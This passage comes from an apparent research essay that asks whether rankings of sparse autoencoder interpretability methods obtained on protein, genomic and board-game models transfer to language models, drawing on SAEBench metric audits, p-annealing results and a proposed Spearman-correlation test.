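- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, such as using gender to predict profession. It removes the features for gender and measures how much the bias falls.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the features for one category, such as one profession, and measures whether this harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for others.

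In some standard settings, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell as an SAE received more training. On synthetic activations with known directions, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. When targeted probe perturbation was repeated on one SAE with new random seeds, removing 50 features each time, the standard deviation of the score was 23% of its mean.

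Sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can classify labelled examples, was more reliable. Results from a version with 113 datasets varied by only 0.2% between seeds, but this version still had trouble distinguishing variants of the same SAE design. The metrics ranked very different SAEs in broadly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but for similar SAEs the average was 0.08, which is close to no agreement.

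The audit is limited because its synthetic activations may not resemble those of a real language model. The biological scores may have similar problems, but no one appears to have audited them in the same way. The audit cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random seed, which could also make counts of Swiss-Prot matches unstable.

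### Evidence on transfer

No published study appears to have ranked one set of interpretability methods on both biological annotations and text metrics. Separate studies allow some rough comparisons:

| Comparison | Biological models | Board-game models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAE features or neurons** | Features usually ahead, nearly tied in Boltz-1 | Not compared | Features ahead |
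| **Matryoshka or TopK** | Tied in the large ESM-2, TopK ahead in the small one | Not compared | Matryoshka ahead on five of eight metrics |
| **Larger dictionary** | More family-specific features | Higher coverage | Better reconstruction and descriptions, more absorption, lower sensitivity |

The first row shows the best agreement. SAE features beat Evo 2's raw activations on most evaluations in *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, and all the SAEs in *SAEBench* beat single activation coordinates at sparse probing. But a testbed has to help researchers choose between competing methods, and almost any method might beat single coordinates.

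Matryoshka SAEs are a more useful test, and their results differ. Parsan and colleagues found that Matryoshka and TopK SAEs tied in the large ESM-2, while TopK did better in the small one. Size matters for language models too. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations appeared in Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues suggest that small models represent the tested concepts too weakly. If a ranking can change between two sizes of one protein model, it may not hold for a language model either, and the smallest models may be the least informative.

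Results from protein and text models agree more closely on reconstruction. In the large ESM-2, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs with the basic activation penalty, once enough features could be active. The basic design was also worst in *SAEBench*. But measuring reconstruction requires no biological labels, so this agreement does not support using such labels to choose a method.

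Board games provide the only example of a method that researchers developed on a testbed and later compared with others on text. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues introduced p-annealing, which replaces the usual sparsity penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^p$$

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, the sum approaches the number of active features, so the penalty depends less on how large each activation is. On the board games, p-annealing beat the basic design and had about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Gated SAEs sometimes reconstructed better but needed 50% more computation.

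On text, with fewer than 100 active features, Gated SAEs again reconstructed best of the three, followed by p-annealing and then the basic design. Two unrelated rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six. P-annealing also showed less absorption than Gated SAEs. However, TopK SAEs, which the board-game study did not include, reconstructed better than all three. Testing on board games therefore revealed a real improvement but not the best available method.

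So far, interpretability methods have moved from language models to biological models. Goodfire, for example, applied techniques from its work on language models to Evo 2. Proponents of a biological testbed have suggested using contrastive feature search, which compares a feature's average activation inside and outside a concept, on other kinds of models. But sparse probing in *SAEBench* already selects features by this kind of difference, following 2023 work on language models, so success on text would not count as a transfer from biology. No method first developed on biological models appears to have proved better than existing methods on a language model.

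A direct test is feasible, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues themselves suggest extending their benchmark to biological models. One could train their seven SAE designs on a protein model and a language model, with several random seeds each, and compare the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of designs and dᵢ is the difference between design i's two ranks. With seven designs, unrelated rankings reach a correlation of 0.71 about 4% of the time, so a lower correlation would be weak evidence of transfer.

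Noise makes this harder. If r_B and r_T are the correlations between repeated runs of the biological and text benchmarks, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(r_B r_T). If r_B is 0.8 and r_T is 0.5, even perfect agreement would appear as a correlation of about 0.63. More designs and more reliable text metrics would help. Including the chess and Othello models in the same study would show whether biology predicts the text ranking better than board games do.
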